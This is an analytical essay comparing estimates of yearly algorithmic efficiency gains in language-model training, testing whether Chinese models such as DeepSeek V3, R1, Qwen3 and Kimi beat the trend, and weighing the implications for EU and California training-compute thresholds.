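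Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by January 2025. He judged V3 somewhat worse, by about a factor of two in compute, so a model up to eight times cheaper would still have been on trend. At $5.6 million, V3 meets that test if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", and concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

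The factor of two is the weakest part of this argument. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), V3 scored 133.1 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. Assuming the two models were equally good, V3 would be on trend if Claude cost about $22 million and would beat the trend by a factor of two if Claude cost $45 million. Amodei said that Claude was much better at real-world coding, which the index may not fully capture. But he had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay defends export controls on chips. Even a factor of two is far below the factor of seven from comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

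Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, published within weeks of R1, noted that V3 had matched or beaten Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. It described this as one example of a long trend and kept the estimate that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. But at that rate a tenfold saving takes 25 months, and V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B.

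In its essay, Epoch AI mainly argued that more efficient training would lead developers to spend more on chips, whereas many commentators expected them to buy fewer if they could do more with each one. Epoch AI reasoned that a better method also makes a very large training run more worthwhile. V3's new methods should help at any scale, unlike distillation, which mainly helps weaker developers catch up. Epoch AI acknowledged that spending could eventually level off, as spending on ordinary computers did after 2000, but so far it hasn't. Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, shows the compute used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020.

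### Higher estimates since late 2025

The value of 3 remained in use for most of 2025. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it in July in his study of how much compute new methods require. In November, *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar value from the prices people pay to run models. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. The remaining gain was about threefold a year after it considered only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the fall in hardware prices.

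*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists this result next to Ho and colleagues' estimate and Amodei's guess. The three imply halving times of 7½, 8 and 6 months. These similar figures support each other less than they appear to, because each is about a different quantity. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to predict text, Amodei guessed at the cost of training, and *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running finished models.

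*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, gave a higher figure in December 2025. It used capability scores for 179 models and a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and his co-authors measured k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

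The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give gains of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. The authors distrust the last figure but found no reason to exclude it. The plausible range across all three is 1 to 50. The paper's other methods give central estimates from 2.7 to 20.

The average k does support one figure used to compare the Chinese models, a gain of about 9 ECI points from ten times the compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.387 units on the paper's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.387 units is about 9 ECI points. The later ECI scores of Llama 3.1 alone give the same rate.

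MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported the highest figures. It used only models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction per year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement gave 60-fold. The author expected a reduction of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

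Commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader agreed that 3× per year was too low but thought 60× was an overestimate. The reader argued that recent models look more efficient than they are because developers are more likely to have trained them for particular benchmarks and more of the test questions have leaked into training data. The reader also pointed out that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which the author considered a real improvement in methods, like the arrival of the Transformer.

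In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, including MIRI's and his own. His best guess, counting both pre-training and post-training, was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. He said these numbers might change from one day to the next. The essay gives his own view, not Epoch AI's official position.

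| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Judgement | 4 | Not given |
| *The Price of Progress*, November 2025 | Prices of running open models | 3 | Not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, December 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Most efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
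| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a newer yearly rate since then.

### How much of this is a new rate?

The best guesses have clearly risen, but a threefold gain per year still lies inside every range in the table. The new work is better evidence that the rate is very uncertain than that it is higher. Even the 2024 estimate became less certain when Epoch AI recalculated its interval with updated data. The central value stayed at threefold, but the top of the range rose to 64-fold.

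Some of the increase also comes from including post-training, which Ho and colleagues excluded in 2024. The later benchmark scores reflect at least part of its effect, so reasoning models raise the newer estimates but couldn't have affected the older one. Pre-training methods might be improving no faster than before.

Chinese releases had little to do with the increase. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes its value of k from Meta's models. It includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family only in a check that also adds distilled models, which gives a slightly lower yearly gain of 5. MIRI also used two Qwen models as a check. Its main data may well include other efficient Chinese models, since MIRI selected whichever models used the least compute. If so, comparing a Chinese model with MIRI's rate would be partly circular, because the model's own efficiency would have helped set that rate.

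In his February essay, Ho used the rate at which methods improve to explain R1, rather than taking R1 as evidence of a higher rate. He wrote that if methods improve several-fold a year, it is less of a mystery that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, especially if it used a lot of distillation.

A single release can't establish the rate of efficiency gains. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month of progress would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. R1 came out four months after o1 and used about a tenth of its estimated compute, which would imply a 1,000-fold yearly gain by the same reasoning. Both comparisons mostly reflect differences between developers.

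Gundlach and colleagues suggested that there may be no single rate of efficiency progress. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before the Transformer, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and only trained larger models each year, their efficiency would still have risen each year relative to the LSTM, but not relative to an earlier Transformer.

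If newer methods work better at larger scale, a value of g measured on the largest American models is too high for a Chinese developer with a tenth of the compute. That developer would have gained less from the field's general progress, so its unexplained factor would be larger. However, the Chinese and American models are all broadly Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of the post-2017 design changes they tested depended very little on scale. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of V3's active parameters, so this is weak evidence about methods that only matter in very large models.

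### What a higher rate does to the Chinese results

The higher estimates make the Chinese models look less exceptional. The table shows four unexplained factors, recalculated using the same guesses for American compute as before. The new figures also account for each Chinese model scoring slightly lower on the ECI than the American model it is compared with.

| Yearly gain, g | R1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | V4-Pro preview |
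|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Compute estimates are often off by a factor of two, so if Ho's new best guess of 10 is right, none of the four models is clearly more efficient than the trend. If the figure is 20, V4-Pro used more compute than expected.

A rate above 3 is probably right here, which favours the rows for 6 and 10. The ECI scores finished models, so the comparison should allow for general progress in both pre-training and post-training, but the 2024 estimate leaves out post-training. V4-Flash-0731, DeepSeek's small model from July 2026, would still be surprising at g = 10, because it would be on trend only if an American rival had been trained with about a third of GPT-4's compute.

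### Company budgets and months behind

Some analysts changed what they measured instead of revising the rate. In January 2025, Amodei had already separated the cost of V3's final training run from DeepSeek's total spending. He cited reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of the major American developers' holdings. On that measure, DeepSeek had no dramatic cost advantage. The number of chips was unconfirmed, and the transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder in 2026 gives a much lower figure. Azhar and Petrovic also used a different measure, basing their estimate for Exponential View on national chip stocks.

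By April 2026 Epoch AI was asking whether efficiency could make up for a tenfold difference in companies' total compute, and it concluded that it probably couldn't, even with distillation. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI described its evidence as limited and didn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

The capability scores fit this conclusion. If two developers have equally good methods, the one with a tenth of the other's compute should score about 9 ECI points lower. At the leaders' pace of 14 points a year, that is a lag of about eight months, and Chinese models have lagged by seven on average. The average lag can therefore be explained without assuming that Chinese developers are unusually efficient. This is only a rough check, because a company's compute budget doesn't determine the size of its training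 runs. MiniMax seems to devote about twice as large a share of its research compute to final runs as OpenAI does, which would shorten the expected lag to between five and six months.

Epoch AI thought the capability gap between American and Chinese AI had stayed roughly constant because the compute gap had. It didn't expect the capability gap to narrow much in the next two or three years. It thought the gap might widen, because American companies are building much larger data centres and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may already be widening.

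Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived doubts about the vast American spending on AI infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*). Sunil Tirumalai, an equity strategist at UBS, asked what would happen if Chinese models became much better and much cheaper. But financial analysts still expected demand for compute to keep rising, as Epoch AI had predicted after R1.

UBS also put a figure on the cost advantage. According to Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, the bank estimated that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. It gave several reasons:

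- Chinese models are smaller.
- Some Chinese mixture-of-experts models activate at most about 10 per cent of their parameters, compared with an estimated 15 to 30 per cent for some American ones.
- Electricity and data centres cost less in China.

Cheaper electricity lowers cost without reducing compute, so a tenth of the cost can mean more than a tenth of the compute. The difference in active parameters probably explains only a small part of the gap, since a larger difference just halved the compute needed in Apple's experiments. The estimate also doesn't adjust for the field's general progress. If a Chinese model arrives seven months after the foreign model it matches, that progress alone accounts for a factor of 1.9 at g = 3 and 3.8 at g = 10. UBS's figure is therefore compatible with a fairly small unexplained factor.

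### The legal thresholds

Neither the European Union nor California seems to have changed its training-compute threshold in response to efficient models. The EU set its threshold of 10^25 FLOP before R1. The European Commission can change it without a new law, but kept it in its July 2025 guidelines. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, was enacted after R1, in September 2025, and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

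By the parameter rule, V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Under recital 111 of the Act, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data also counts, so post-training could put the model over the threshold. If post-training used a tenth as much compute as pre-training, the total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead cost a tenth as much money, the chips probably did less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training, and post-training added only 1 to 4 per cent to the compute. The total would then be between 9.8 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

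V4-Pro is more likely to be above the 10^25 threshold than below it. The parameter rule also leaves out the compute used for attention, synthetic data and the stretches of training that DeepSeek had to repeat. But DeepSeek hasn't published enough for an outsider to show that V4-Pro passed the threshold.

K3 is a clearer case because it passes the European threshold at 16 trillion training tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for the much smaller K2. At a more plausible 30 trillion tokens, its training compute would be almost twice the threshold. Neither model comes near California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would take 160 trillion tokens for K3 and 340 trillion for V4-Pro.

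The more serious problem is that the thresholds don't rank models by capability. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it above the EU threshold, and its score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts to about 125 on the ECI. V4-Flash-0731 scored 154 with a quarter of the threshold compute, not counting post-training. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, so the EU could regulate V4-Flash-0731 without changing the threshold. But the Commission would have to test the model first, and much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it applies before anyone has run a test.

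Lowering the threshold would keep it at a constant level of capability. To cover what 10^25 FLOP could achieve in January 2025, it would have to be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026 if the yearly gain g is 3, and 1.3 × 10^23 if g is 10. The required threshold therefore varies tenfold depending on g, which is uncertain. A low threshold would also cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

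Epoch AI was concerned about the opposite problem, that growing training runs would push too many models over a fixed line. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. It projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 depending on how much companies invest and how many of them compete. By the start of 2030, it projected over 200. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with that many models or raise their thresholds over time.

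Barnett also pointed out that when a given capability takes less compute to reach, governments have a harder time monitoring everyone who could reach it. He recommended combining limits on compute with other legal measures. Raising the thresholds would make this problem worse. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP to keep the number of regulated models manageable, V4-Pro and K3 would both fall below it.
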